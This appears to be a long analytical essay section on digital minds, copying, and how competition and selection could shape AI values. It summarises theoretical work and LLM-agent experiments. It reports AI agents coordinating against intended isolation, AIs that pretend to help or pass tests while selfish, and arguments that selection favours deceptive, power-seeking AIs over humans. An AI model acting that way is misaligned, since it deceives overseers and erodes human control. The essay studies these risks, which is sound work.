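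A forum critique, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the strong claim a group may have because it is large with the strong claim a single mind may have because it gains unusually much from each dollar. The distinction matters for deciding what is fair, but enough digital minds with ordinary needs could still outvote humans.

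Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise over resources. For example, digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into well-being could get 99.99 percent of everything and humans 0.01 percent. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would find this almost as good as giving those minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because the economy would be much larger.

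Such a split would be harder to maintain once humans were a tiny minority. One approach is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve it and will design their successors to want the same. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that engineering minds to consent may be wrong, as it might be wrong to engineer children to consent. They reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and might as well choose ones with good consequences.

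### When growth outruns a treaty

States that divide territory or resources by treaty have a similar problem. Suppose A and B start equally strong and agree to equal shares. If A's population doubles every year and B's every two years, A has 97 percent of their combined population after ten years. Even if A doubles every ten months and B every eleven, A ends up with 68 percent.

If a larger population makes a side stronger, A will eventually be able to take much more than half the territory by force, and B has a reason to attack before that happens. They could instead agree to keep each side's share proportional to its population. The treaty would then continue to match their relative strength, but each side would gain territory by making copies.

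These shifts should slow once every source of energy within reach has an owner, because a power can then add minds only by running them more efficiently or by taking energy from others. If populations double every year, all of that energy will be owned within decades, so copying would unsettle treaties mainly around the time of the AI transition.

### Groups of copies that act as one

Copying may also reduce the number of independent parties. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses the term "superorganisms" for groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A member might accept deletion because another copy will carry on its projects. Some people may already think this way. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a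 machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

A superorganism can save a mind at its most alert, run a copy for a short task, then delete the copy and start a fresh one. By Hanson's calculation, a copy that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen. The superorganism can also test training methods on thousands of copies and keep the best results.

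Frequently replacing its members keeps a superorganism united, because no copy runs long enough to develop different aims. The members can trust each other without contracts or courts, so they mostly avoid the bargaining failures that lead separate powers to fight. Copies that run longer may be less united. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

Conflict between superorganisms could be worse. Shulman imagines two powers that can each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the attacker would lose 90 percent of its population. People who care about their own survival would see this as a disaster. A superorganism might see it as no worse than its everyday deletions, since it could replace the dead as it built new hardware. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in less than four months.

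Even so, war isn't inevitable when a side loses little from casualties. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, suppose A loses only 1 by fighting instead of 10. The smallest share it will accept rises from 50 to 59, but B will still concede up to 70. A deal is still possible, but there is less room for one, and A has less reason to avoid the gambles that can cause a war. In 1994, Hanson doubted that uploading had clear military implications beyond the risks of rapid change. He also points out in *The Age of Em* that ems who don't fear death would still fear the destruction that war causes.

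METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 AI agents communicated and coordinated during an evaluation in which OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. AI agents can therefore organize in large numbers without being told to. These agents were not necessarily a superorganism, because they ran on more than one model, had similar short-term goals and sometimes came into conflict. METR did not investigate how training produced the behavior or whether it is part of a broader pattern.

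### Limits on copying, and the power that refuses them

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying by imagining people who can put garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Such people could soon bankrupt any welfare system, so societies would probably restrict reproduction. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs, or get a permit under a quota. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

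A bond can serve as an endowment to support a new mind even if wages collapse. Both the bond and Hanson's tax make copying more expensive, but the tax money goes to people who lose from the change, not to the new mind. A quota limits the number of copies directly, though someone has to decide who gets the permits.

A power that refuses these limits can outgrow those that accept them. Suppose A and B start with equal populations, and each earns enough every year to double its population. B requires each new mind to receive an endowment equal to the price of its hardware, so it can afford only half as many new minds and grows by 50 percent a year. After ten years, A's population has grown 1,024-fold and B's 58-fold, and A has about 95 percent of the total. B's citizens may be more secure financially, and B could invest their endowments in A's economy to share in its growth. But those investments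 are worth something only if A, by then far stronger, chooses to honor them.

A small power could do the same. If a country with 1 percent of the world's digital minds doubles their number every month while the others keep theirs constant, it has more than half of the total after seven months. If it doubles them every year, this takes seven years, and the others have time to negotiate, stop selling it computer chips or drop their own limits on copying. How much time they have depends on whether Hanson or Caplan is right about the speed of growth. Hanson told io9 that places with permissive rules "would soon dominate the world." Shulman expects other countries to abandon their rules in response, or the unregulated country to spread its values as it grows, possibly by force.

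Hanson also argues that a ban on uploading in some countries would only delay it until another country went ahead. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the eventual change would be more sudden, and the first emulated people could fill more of the world's jobs before anyone else could compete.

A worldwide limit on copying would remove the advantage of refusing to limit it, but it would also have to cover secret copies. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could regulate copying, but only with extensive surveillance, which he considers hard to manage. If inspectors came once a year and secret copies doubled every month, a thousand copies could become about four million between visits. But the copies would need computers and electricity, and inspectors might find it easier to count data centers and power stations than minds.

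## How competition could select for worse values

Values can become common simply because the agents that hold them survive, grow or make copies more than other agents do, and they may not be values people would call good. For example, a power that outgrows its rivals by refusing to limit copying also spreads its values, without having to persuade or conquer anyone.

### What selection requires

Selection happens in any population whose members differ and pass on their differences to copies or successors, if some of those differences affect how many copies or successors they have. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions in this general form in 1970. They don't require genes, so they can apply to software and institutions as well as animals.

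AI systems meet all three conditions for selection. Developers train models in different ways. Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and developers often train new models on the output of old ones. Models that bring in more money and attention get more computers to run on. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that an AI can become more common without wanting to reproduce, if its behavior leads people to run more copies of it.

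Firms also meet the conditions. They differ in how they treat workers and customers, successful ones expand while others go bankrupt, and rivals imitate the winners. But firms inherit traits less reliably than software does, because a new chief executive can change a firm's habits within a year.

Selection among states is weaker still. There are only about 200 of them, they seldom disappear, and luck plays a large part in which ones grow. But a state run by AI systems might be able to copy its institutions exactly into every new colony, which would make inheritance much more reliable.

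Selection affects values only through behavior. If two AI systems have different values but act the same way, they grow equally fast and neither displaces the other. Competition therefore selects for worse values only if good values lead AI systems to do things that slow their growth, or keep them from doing things that would speed it up.

### How fast it works

Suppose one AI in a thousand belongs to a new type whose numbers grow 1 percent faster per generation than everyone else's. The ratio of the new type to the rest starts at 1 to 999 and rises by 1 percent each generation. The new type makes up 99.9 percent of the population when the ratio reaches 999 to 1, which is 998,001 times its starting value. This takes ln(998,001)/ln(1.01), or about 1,400 generations.

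How long that is in years depends on the length of a generation. Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and deploying a model, which they estimate takes three months to a year. Software that revised and copied itself daily would have much shorter generations.

| Growth advantage per generation | Generations to go from 0.1% to 99.9% | At 25 years each | At 3 months each | At 1 day each |
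|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 345,000 years | 3,500 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 1,400 | 35,000 years | 350 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 145 | 3,600 years | 36 years | 5 months |

Much of the change is hard to notice. With a 1 percent advantage, the new type needs about 230 generations to grow from 0.1 to 1 percent of the population. At three months per generation, that takes about 58 years, and inspectors who checked then would find that 99 percent of AI systems still belonged to the old types.

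These figures assume that the advantage stays the same. A trait that helps in one decade and hurts in the next may never take over. Most new types also die out by chance while they are rare. In a standard biological model, a single newcomer with a 1 percent advantage has only about a 2 percent chance of founding a lasting line.

Selection among a fixed set of types also stops once the fastest-growing type has taken over, unless new types appear or conditions change. Very fast selection would therefore do most of its damage around the AI transition, as the hinge claim implies. Selection that takes centuries fits the critic's view better, because people in each century might still be able to stop it.

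### Worse by whose standard

Values that spread by selection are not necessarily worse. Here, values are worse if the agents who hold them would produce much less of what people today would want after careful and informed reflection. Most people would probably want a future with conscious experience, happiness, beauty, leisure and care for the weak, and with little suffering.

People could dispute this standard. Someone who thinks a future is good whenever its inhabitants get what they want might be content with a world of machines that want only factories and have plenty of them. A person who admires power for its own sake might see nothing wrong with a world in which the most powerful always win. People today may also be wrong about some things, so a few of the changes they would dislike could be improvements.

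A world shaped entirely by competition might also keep some of what people value. Its inhabitants would need intelligence and a great deal of knowledge to build starships. They would also be conscious if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers it an open question whether it does, and he is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He also doubts that agents who cooperate because it benefits them would be kind to the weak. He thinks such a world is likely enough to be very bad that people shouldn't simply let unlimited competition run. The hazard here is the loss of most of the future's value, so a world that was merely harsher than people would like might not count.

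### Which traits are supposed to win

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways that competition among digital minds could go wrong. In one, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs that do it more efficiently, until no conscious minds remain. In the other, minds remain conscious but give up art, humor and play. Bostrom suggests that people enjoy these things partly because they once helped our ancestors show off abilities that are hard to fake. Digital minds might have easier ways to prove their abilities, such as letting others inspect them.

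Bostrom's argument therefore assumes that the things that make life worthwhile use up resources and no longer bring a competitive advantage large enough to make up for it. This may well be true of hobbies, but nobody knows whether an unconscious mind could do the same work as a conscious one with fewer resources. Bostrom presents both outcomes as possibilities and argues that only a singleton could reliably prevent them.

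Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) argues more generally that whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, some will do so, and the rest have to follow or fall behind. In one of his examples, early farmers often had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers displaced their neighbors.

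Alexander assumes that competitors can gain an advantage by giving up almost any value, and that they will keep finding ways to do so, but he doesn't predict which traits will win. He lists four things that have limited this so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. The first two may weaken as AI advances, because copying AI systems can use up spare resources within decades, and software doesn't need sleep as human workers do. The need to please customers and voters protects people only while they still have money and votes.

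Dan Hendrycks applies the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that hesitate. He expects the most successful AI systems to be those that deceive people, gain power and put their own interests first. Selfish species, he argues, usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic toward other species, so AI systems that sacrifice their own growth for humans should be outcompeted.

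Competition can favor selfish and deceitful systems only if the people who decide which systems to copy fail to notice these traits or tolerate them. An assistant that customers catch lying may lose its market and be copied less. Dog breeders have likewise long selected for obedience. But breeders can see how a dog behaves and have no reason to fear it, whereas an AI that behaves well only during tests could pass every inspection and spread.

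### Races that everyone loses

Arguments like Alexander's often combine two problems that Carlsmith separates. In the first, competition leaves all competitors worse off, by their own standards, than they would be under some available alternative. In the second, agents with good values are at a disadvantage because of those values. An agreement can solve the first problem but may not help with the second.

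One of Alexander's examples, a lake with a thousand fish farms, shows the first problem. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm in the lake $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700. If a single owner then switches off his filter, he earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. Each owner has the same reason to do this, and if they all do, they all earn nothing again.

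None of these owners has bad values. They all prefer $700 to nothing, so they would all vote for a rule that made filters compulsory. Arms races work the same way, because two rivals that fear each other would both rather stay evenly matched with smaller armies.

Hanson describes a much larger race of this kind in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). The colonists who travel fastest and move on soonest reach new star systems first, so their descendants gradually fill the frontier. They may use up much of what they find to reach the next system sooner, even if nearly everyone would prefer to go slowly and waste less.

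Suppose two powers, A and B, are racing for 100 star systems, and going fast burns 40 percent of whatever a power reaches. If they go at the same speed, each reaches 50 systems. If only one goes fast, it reaches 90 and the other reaches 10.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A keeps 50, B keeps 50 | A keeps 10, B keeps 54 |
| **A goes fast** | A keeps 54, B keeps 10 | A keeps 30, B keeps 30 |

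Whatever B does, A keeps more by going fast, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and end up with 30 systems' worth of resources each, when they could have had 50 by going slower. Both would gain from a treaty that held them to the slower speed, if they could enforce it across interstellar distances. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help powers avoid many such losses, because nobody wants them. The obstacles are mainly secrecy and promises that powers can't trust, which also cause wars and failed bargains.

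### Whether good values can copy a winning strategy

The second problem would disappear if agents with good values could do everything their rivals do. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), gave this idea its usual name in discussions of AI. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

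Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with paper clips and another wants to fill it with happy lives. Both need energy, factories and defenses, so the second can copy everything the first does until the time comes to use the resources. If 100 agents start with equal shares and 99 of them copy the strategy of the hundredth, all are in the same position. On average, each should end up with the same share as the others, so the 99 should keep about 99 percent of whatever is left. (If the strategy is destructive, less will be left for everyone.)

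The strategy-stealing assumption supports the hinge claim because, if it holds, people who get AI right at the start need not fear gradual defeat later. But the assumption can fail in several ways.

**Agents that only want to expand.** Carlsmith imagines agents with "locust-like" values, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If B has such values in the race for 100 star systems, it loses nothing it cares about by burning resources. A has to choose between 10 intact systems and 50 partly burned ones, while B is happy to go fast whatever A chooses. A treaty that only slowed both down would help A and give B nothing.

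Carlsmith's conclusion that coordination doesn't solve this problem may be slightly too strong. If B cares only about how much it consumes, A could offer it 55 systems in return for leaving the other 45 alone. B would then consume 55 systems instead of 50, and A would keep 45 systems' worth of resources instead of 30. But the two would need a border that B couldn't gain by crossing, and more than half the systems would still be lost. If B also cares about speed for its own sake, it would want more in return for giving up the race.

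Competition can produce such values in AIs that did not start out with them. Most agents want resources as a means to something else. An agent that comes to want them for their own sake spends them only on growth, so it grows faster. If one AI spends 2 percent of its income on its owners' happiness and another spends 1 percent, the second has an advantage of about 1 percent, and an AI that spends nothing has a similar advantage over the second. Selection can favor each of these small steps even if no AI chooses to become a locust.

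Agents that refuse to lie, break promises or threaten the innocent have fewer strategies to choose from. The most effective strategy might also require large-scale suffering or tyranny, in which case a good agent that adopted it would destroy what it cares about. Free societies have done better than dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers only about a century, and that many political systems that future technology could support have never existed.

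**Neglect of safeguards against drift.** An agent that wants its values to last has to check its copies and successors for changes. A rival that doesn't care what its successors value can put that effort into growth. If the checks reduce growth by 1 percent per generation, the rival's line takes over on the same timescale as before, about 1,400 generations from a starting share of 0.1 percent. But its successors' values may change many times on the way, so the winner may not share the rival's original values and may be an agent that nobody, including the rival, would have wanted.

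A power that cares about people has to protect their bodies, which need clean air and food and can't move to another computer when an attack begins. A rival made entirely of software doesn't have this weakness.

Keeping people safe puts a power at a much greater disadvantage if it has to give up resources repeatedly rather than once. Suppose two powers start out equal and otherwise grow at the same rate. If one sets aside 1 percent of its resources for people once, the rest will always be 99 percent as large as its rival's resources. If it has to give up 1 percent every generation, it will be 37 percent as large as its rival after 100 generations. A fixed reserve for a few billion people would be closer to the first case, because its share of a growing economy would keep shrinking. Constant defense against new weapons would be closer to the second.

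Caution can also be a disadvantage. A power that stops to think about whether its plans are wise may fall behind one that doesn't. Even a perfectly obedient AI might not be able to copy a rival's strategy if its owners care mostly about the next few years or don't understand the strategy. The owners could remove part of this disadvantage by telling the AI to gather resources and leave decisions about how to use them for later, but they would have to trust it with plans they couldn't understand.

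The contest is fairer than this list implies in one respect, because bad values can also be a handicap. A sadist uses resources on cruelty, and a dictator may insist on building monuments or appointing loyal but incompetent subordinates. Good values need to match only the rivals that actually exist, rather than every conceivable one, provided nobody creates something like a locust or lets one evolve. This is harder in a world with many powers, because more kinds of rival exist.

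Copying a rival also does people little good unless the competition eventually ends. A power that wants to create happy lives can delay doing so while it builds factories and defenses. If the competition never ends, it may have to delay forever, and the universe will then look much the same as if the locusts had won.

### Competition as a source of cooperation

Beren, who raised the worry that expansionists will end up with most of the territory, also gives reasons to doubt that competition destroys everything good. He points out that the ocean contains a great many kinds of plankton, even though they compete intensely for sunlight and nutrients in water that is much the same everywhere. If competition always led to one perfect competitor, there should be only one kind.

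Beren gives several reasons for this diversity. An organism that uses more energy on one ability has less for others, and each further improvement usually helps less than the last. Every new species also creates opportunities for others that eat it or live on its waste. Finally, when one species becomes very common, those that specialize in exploiting it do well, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Beren compares it to weaker countries uniting against a rising power.

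In that case, the calculation of 1,400 generations can be badly wrong. Suppose the new type has a 1 percent advantage when rare, but the advantage falls steadily as the type spreads and reaches zero at 30 percent of the population. The type will then stop spreading near 30 percent and never reach 99.9 percent. Still, diversity alone protects very little of what people value, since an ecosystem of a thousand kinds of unconscious factory would also be diverse.

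Beren's second argument starts from the fact that human kindness, friendship and sense of justice evolved under intense competition. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favored affection toward allies and anger at cheats. Societies later turned these feelings into abstract ideals such as honor, charity and liberal tolerance, which help large numbers of strangers work together. Beren thinks societies of AI systems might arrive at similar ideals for similar reasons.

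He argues that this happens only under certain conditions, most importantly roughly equal power, gains from trade, repeated dealings, and memories of who behaved well. He is unsure whether advanced AI would meet these conditions.

An AI can have a reason to stay on good terms with others even if it is stronger than each of them. If one AI has 30 percent of all military strength and seven others have 10 percent each, any four of the others together are stronger than it is, so it has a reason to avoid conflict with most of them. An AI with 60 percent would not have this reason, because it would be stronger than all the others combined. In a multipolar world, the major powers could have this reason to stay on good terms with each other, but they probably wouldn't have it with ordinary people.

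AI systems that specialize should often gain from trading with one another. Beren worries, however, that systems with a single goal each, such as making paper clips or making staplers, would have less to offer one another than people do, because people want many different things at different times. Such systems could still gain by avoiding war. Humans may have little to trade once machines do all work more cheaply.

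Repeated dealings make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player that betrays a cooperative player gains 2 now, but loses 2 in every later round if the betrayal ends all future cooperation. A player that doesn't discount the future should therefore cooperate if it expects more than one further round on average. AI systems could run for centuries and deal with one another thousands of times a day, so they should easily meet this condition, except when a betrayal would destroy the other side and leave no later rounds.

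Reputation may be harder to maintain because an AI can change its weights overnight or act through a new copy with no history. A good record is weak evidence of how a system will behave once it has been altered. Inspection could replace reputation if rivals allowed it. Beren suggests that AI systems might read one another's minds so well that deceit became impossible. They would then cooperate even more than people do, but might have no need to value honesty or loyalty.

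Great intelligence could have the same effect. Beren thinks human moral rules are partly shortcuts. People can't calculate the consequences of each possible theft, so they learn that stealing is wrong. An AI that could work out exactly when betrayal was safe might keep almost all its promises but break the few that mattered most.

AI systems of similar strength will probably find ways to cooperate, and some of their rules may look familiar. But those rules might not protect anyone who is too weak to retaliate or has nothing to offer. Human cooperation, for example, has done little to protect chickens. The evidence from human evolution is also biased. People judge the results of competition by values that competition produced, so it is unsurprising that they approve of many of them. The same process also produced cruelty toward outsiders. A different competition, among minds with different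 bodies and needs, might produce values that satisfy those minds just as well but seem worthless to us.

### A model in which helping people can pay

Hendrycks expects AI systems that help people to their own detriment to become less common. Lo and Zhao ask when selection might instead favor them. In their model, a lineage is a family of AI systems that share a policy and pass it on. The policy sets the probability that each member will be "aligned," meaning that it uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans. Otherwise, the member is "self-directed" and uses all its resources to make more copies.

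Helping humans would survive competition among AI lineages only if it gave the helpful lineages a benefit that their rivals didn't get. Making humanity richer would not be enough. Richer humans might support more AI systems, but selfish lineages would benefit as much as helpful ones without using any resources to help.

Disasters can make a lineage of AI systems depend on humans for repairs. Members of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them at once. This happens with probability p in each generation. Humans then repair an aligned member with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is one half, they don't distinguish between the two, and if s is 1, they repair every aligned member and no self-directed ones. A lineage may also be able to repair itself without human help.

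When humans offer repairs but no other reward, and s is above one half, the share of aligned behavior that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h/H)/(2s − 1)

Here h is the lineage's ability to repair itself and H is the ability of humans to repair it. The share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second is the amount lost because humans sometimes repair selfish members, and the third is the amount lost because the lineage can repair itself without humans.

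For example, if there is a disaster in 2 percent of generations, helping uses 10 percent of resources, humans never misjudge an AI, and no lineage can repair itself, then f is 0.02/0.10, or 20 percent. A lineage that never helps dies out in the first disaster, while one that always helps survives but grows more slowly in normal times. Over 50 generations that include one disaster, a lineage in which 20 percent help loses four fifths of its members in the disaster but grows about 9 percent faster than the lineage that always helps in each of the other 49 generations. It ends up about 13 times as large as that lineage.

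This result depends on humans judging accurately and on lineages still needing humans for repair. With the disaster rate and other assumptions unchanged, the share falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent if humans judge correctly only 90 percent of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 86 percent of the time. Even with perfect judgment, the share falls to zero once a lineage can repair itself about a fifth as well as humans can.

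Competition may also destroy the conditions that make helping people worthwhile. AI lineages can put resources into repairing themselves, and once self-repair protects them with fewer resources than helping people does, selection favors switching to it completely. A growing AI population may also have to share a fixed amount of human repair work, so each AI gets less of it. Judging AI systems is a public good, like spending on safety, and in the model the people who do it die out if they gain no special benefit from it.

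Direct rewards work better. If humans also give aligned systems enough extra hardware or money in normal times to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favors systems that always help. With perfect judgment, a 10 percent reward is enough to offset a 10 percent loss.

Lo and Zhao then ask whether the helpful share would be large enough for humans to survive as the number of AI systems keeps growing. They drew 400,000 combinations of parameter values from ranges chosen for illustration, with no lineage able to repair itself. The share was large enough in only 2.4 percent of the combinations, rising to 36 percent when they added a reward of 20 percent. They stress that these figures are not real-world probabilities, because nobody has good measurements of the quantities involved.

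In the model, AI systems can't drive humans to extinction if they can't repair themselves at all, because a shrinking human population can repair fewer AI systems, so the next disasters reduce the number of AI systems too. This protection disappears once AI systems can survive disasters and grow without people.

Punishing selfish systems helps only up to a point. In one example, humans misjudge 10 percent of AI systems and limit the copying of any that they judge selfish. Helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 percent, while pretending to help reduces it by 15 percent but always fools the humans. Selection favors real help only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. With a smaller penalty, openly selfish systems grow fastest. With a larger one, pretenders do, because honest helpers lose too much growth when humans misjudge them.

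Lo and Zhao's definition of alignment covers only behavior, so an AI can count as aligned whatever it ultimately wants. The model also treats members of a lineage as acting independently. If they all act together, a lineage can't mix the two behaviors, and selection favors either full alignment or none. More capable AI systems might foresee selection and change how they respond to it, for instance by agreeing among themselves to keep helping people. The formula is better evidence about which conditions matter than about what share of AI systems will be friendly.

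Changes in behavior could also take a long time in this model. Lo and Zhao simulated 40 generations in which humans rewarded helpful systems and penalized selfish ones, and then removed the rewards and penalties. They tried three combinations of disaster rate, cost and accuracy of judgment. In the long run, helpful behavior fell to 48, 38 or 20 percent, depending on the combination. But over the first 50 AI generations, which they treat as one human generation, it averaged at least 87 percent in all three. It typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come within 5 percentage points of its final level. At six months per generation, that is 300 to 1,100 years, so the people who removed the controls would probably never see the long-run result.

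## What experiments show about selection among AI agents

Researchers have begun running selection experiments on language models. In most of these experiments, an agent is an unchanging model plus a short text that tells it how to behave. Agents that do well pass their text on to new agents, and agents that do badly disappear.

### A market that paid for wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of 20 agents that answer arithmetic problems for money. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

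An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent took its place. To make the new agent's prompt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation. Neither the agents nor the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback on whether their answers were right, so none of them could plan to exploit the rules.

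The researchers ran three versions of the market ten times each. One fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The neutral version had no money, and each round it replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

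| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Inaccuracy was the undesirable trait that arose without being rewarded. In the market that charged for tokens, agents earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Accuracy collapsed because the model multiplies large numbers reliably only when it writes out the steps, and writing them out cost money. By the end, prompts in that market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory."

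In the neutral version, which had no selection, accuracy still rose by 29 points, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, the rise could also be chance. Selection may therefore explain only about 27 of the 57 points gained in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against Claude's tendency toward thoroughness and left accuracy 57 points below the neutral version.

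Selection was also fast. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, although they replaced agents just as often. Selection hadn't finished, because the average agent used 160 tokens and was still losing 60 units per round.

A customer who checked the sums would have stopped paying. Pilgrim and colleagues think such selection is more likely to matter where buyers can't or don't check the work. That could include much of what states and companies may want from advanced AI, such as advice on strategy, where mistakes take years to show.

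### A farming economy in which agents can refuse to trade

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could keep one another generous to humans after humans have lost control of the economy. In his experiment, 50 farms grow barley and 50 grow hops, and OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna makes every farm's decisions. To make beer, a farm needs a partner that grows the other crop. It can then give some of its beer to humans and invest the rest in expansion.

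Each farm has a constitution, a short list of written principles that its partner can see before deciding whether to trade. Forty farms die each round, and the survivors compete for the vacant land. The more a farm invests, the more likely it is to win a vacant farm, which then inherits the winner's constitution. At the end of each round, the model also revises every constitution based on what just happened.

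Generous farms lose quickly if they can't refuse to trade with selfish ones. Suppose 99 farms give half their beer to humans and one selfish farm gives none. The selfish farm invests twice as much as each of the others. Since 40 percent of the land changes hands each round, it and its descendants would make up most of the farms after about 15 rounds. But if the 99 refuse to trade with it, it makes no beer, has nothing to invest and wins no land.

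Refusing to trade with selfish farms works only while generous farms are common, because the generous farms lose trades too. If 20 percent of farms are selfish, a generous farm that refuses them can trade 80 percent of the time. It gives away half its beer, so it invests 0.4 units on average. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, so it invests 0.2. If 40 percent of farms are selfish, a generous farm invests 0.3 on average and a selfish one invests 0.4. Selfish farms invest more than generous ones once they make up over a third of the total.

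Chassang tested four constitutions. In each run, all 100 farms started with the same one.

- The altruist constitution told farms to give at least 50 percent of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds.
- The enforcer constitution added a rule to refuse any partner that did not commit to giving at least 40 percent.
- The norm enforcer constitution also told farms to refuse partners that were not selective themselves, or that did not demand the same selectiveness of their own partners.
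- The pragmatic constitution kept these rules but relaxed them in bad times. Farms gave only 30 percent when their partner had made no commitment to humans, and they dropped most trade restrictions when average giving fell below 40 percent.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
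| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

(Figures are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds.)

Generosity declined under every constitution. By the last 20 rounds, farms that started with any of the first three gave humans only about 6 percent of their beer. Few became openly selfish, but their promises to humans grew weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best.

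### Whether enforcers need enforcing

In theory, farms that give generously but trade with anyone do exactly as well as enforcers when there are no selfish farms. When a few selfish farms appear, these lenient farms do better because they turn nobody away. As they spread, fewer farms punish selfishness, and selfish farms can return. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, describe the same problem in a donation game and call agents that cooperate but never punish "second-order free riders."

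A rule against trading with lenient farms recreates the problem at the next level, because farms can obey the rule without requiring their partners to obey it. Chassang proves that any finite series of such rules can be lost one by one, starting with the highest, because no farm checks whether its partners follow that one. A rule that requires partners to have the same rule, including this requirement, avoids the problem. If all farms follow it, the population is very large, and mutants are rare, no mutant can spread.

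Real populations are finite and keep changing, and this defeats even the self-enforcing rule. Suppose there are N farms, enforcers give away a share s of their beer, and farms very occasionally switch between enforcing and selfishness, equally often in each direction. In the long run, enforcers hold the economy for a fraction of the time equal to

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

With only ten farms and half the beer going to humans, that is about 0.2 percent. If s is one half, selfish farms need to reach only a third of the population before selection spreads them through the rest, whereas enforcers need to reach two thirds to come back.

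Pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap by acting like selfish farms when outnumbered and resuming their generosity once they have a large majority. In the same simple model, they hold the economy at least half the time in the long run if they set the thresholds high enough. But humans get nothing from the enforcers while the enforcers are in the minority.

The experiment supports some parts of this theory better than others. Pragmatic farms gave humans the most and altruists the least, and Chassang found the same highest and lowest givers with Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini. The evidence that enforcers need enforcing is weaker. Norm enforcers gave a larger share than ordinary enforcers, but they refused so many trades that humans received hardly any more beer. In one of two single runs with gpt-5-mini, norm enforcers gave a smaller share.

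It is also unclear how much of the decline was due to selection, because the Chassang experiment had no version without it. In each round, the model had a one-in-four chance of picking one of a farm's ten slots for principles and writing a new principle there from scratch. If the rule about giving to humans never returned once it was lost, these rewrites alone would erase it from about 92 percent of farms in 100 rounds. Constitutions with several lines about humans may have lasted longer partly because one rewrite couldn't remove them all.

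Chassang's strongest assumption is that farms can see one another's real principles. A farm that could show partners a generous constitution while following a selfish one would get all the trades an altruistic farm gets and still keep all its beer. His method also needs production to stay spread among many agents, since a company that grew both crops itself would not need anyone's approval.

### Users who copy their more successful peers

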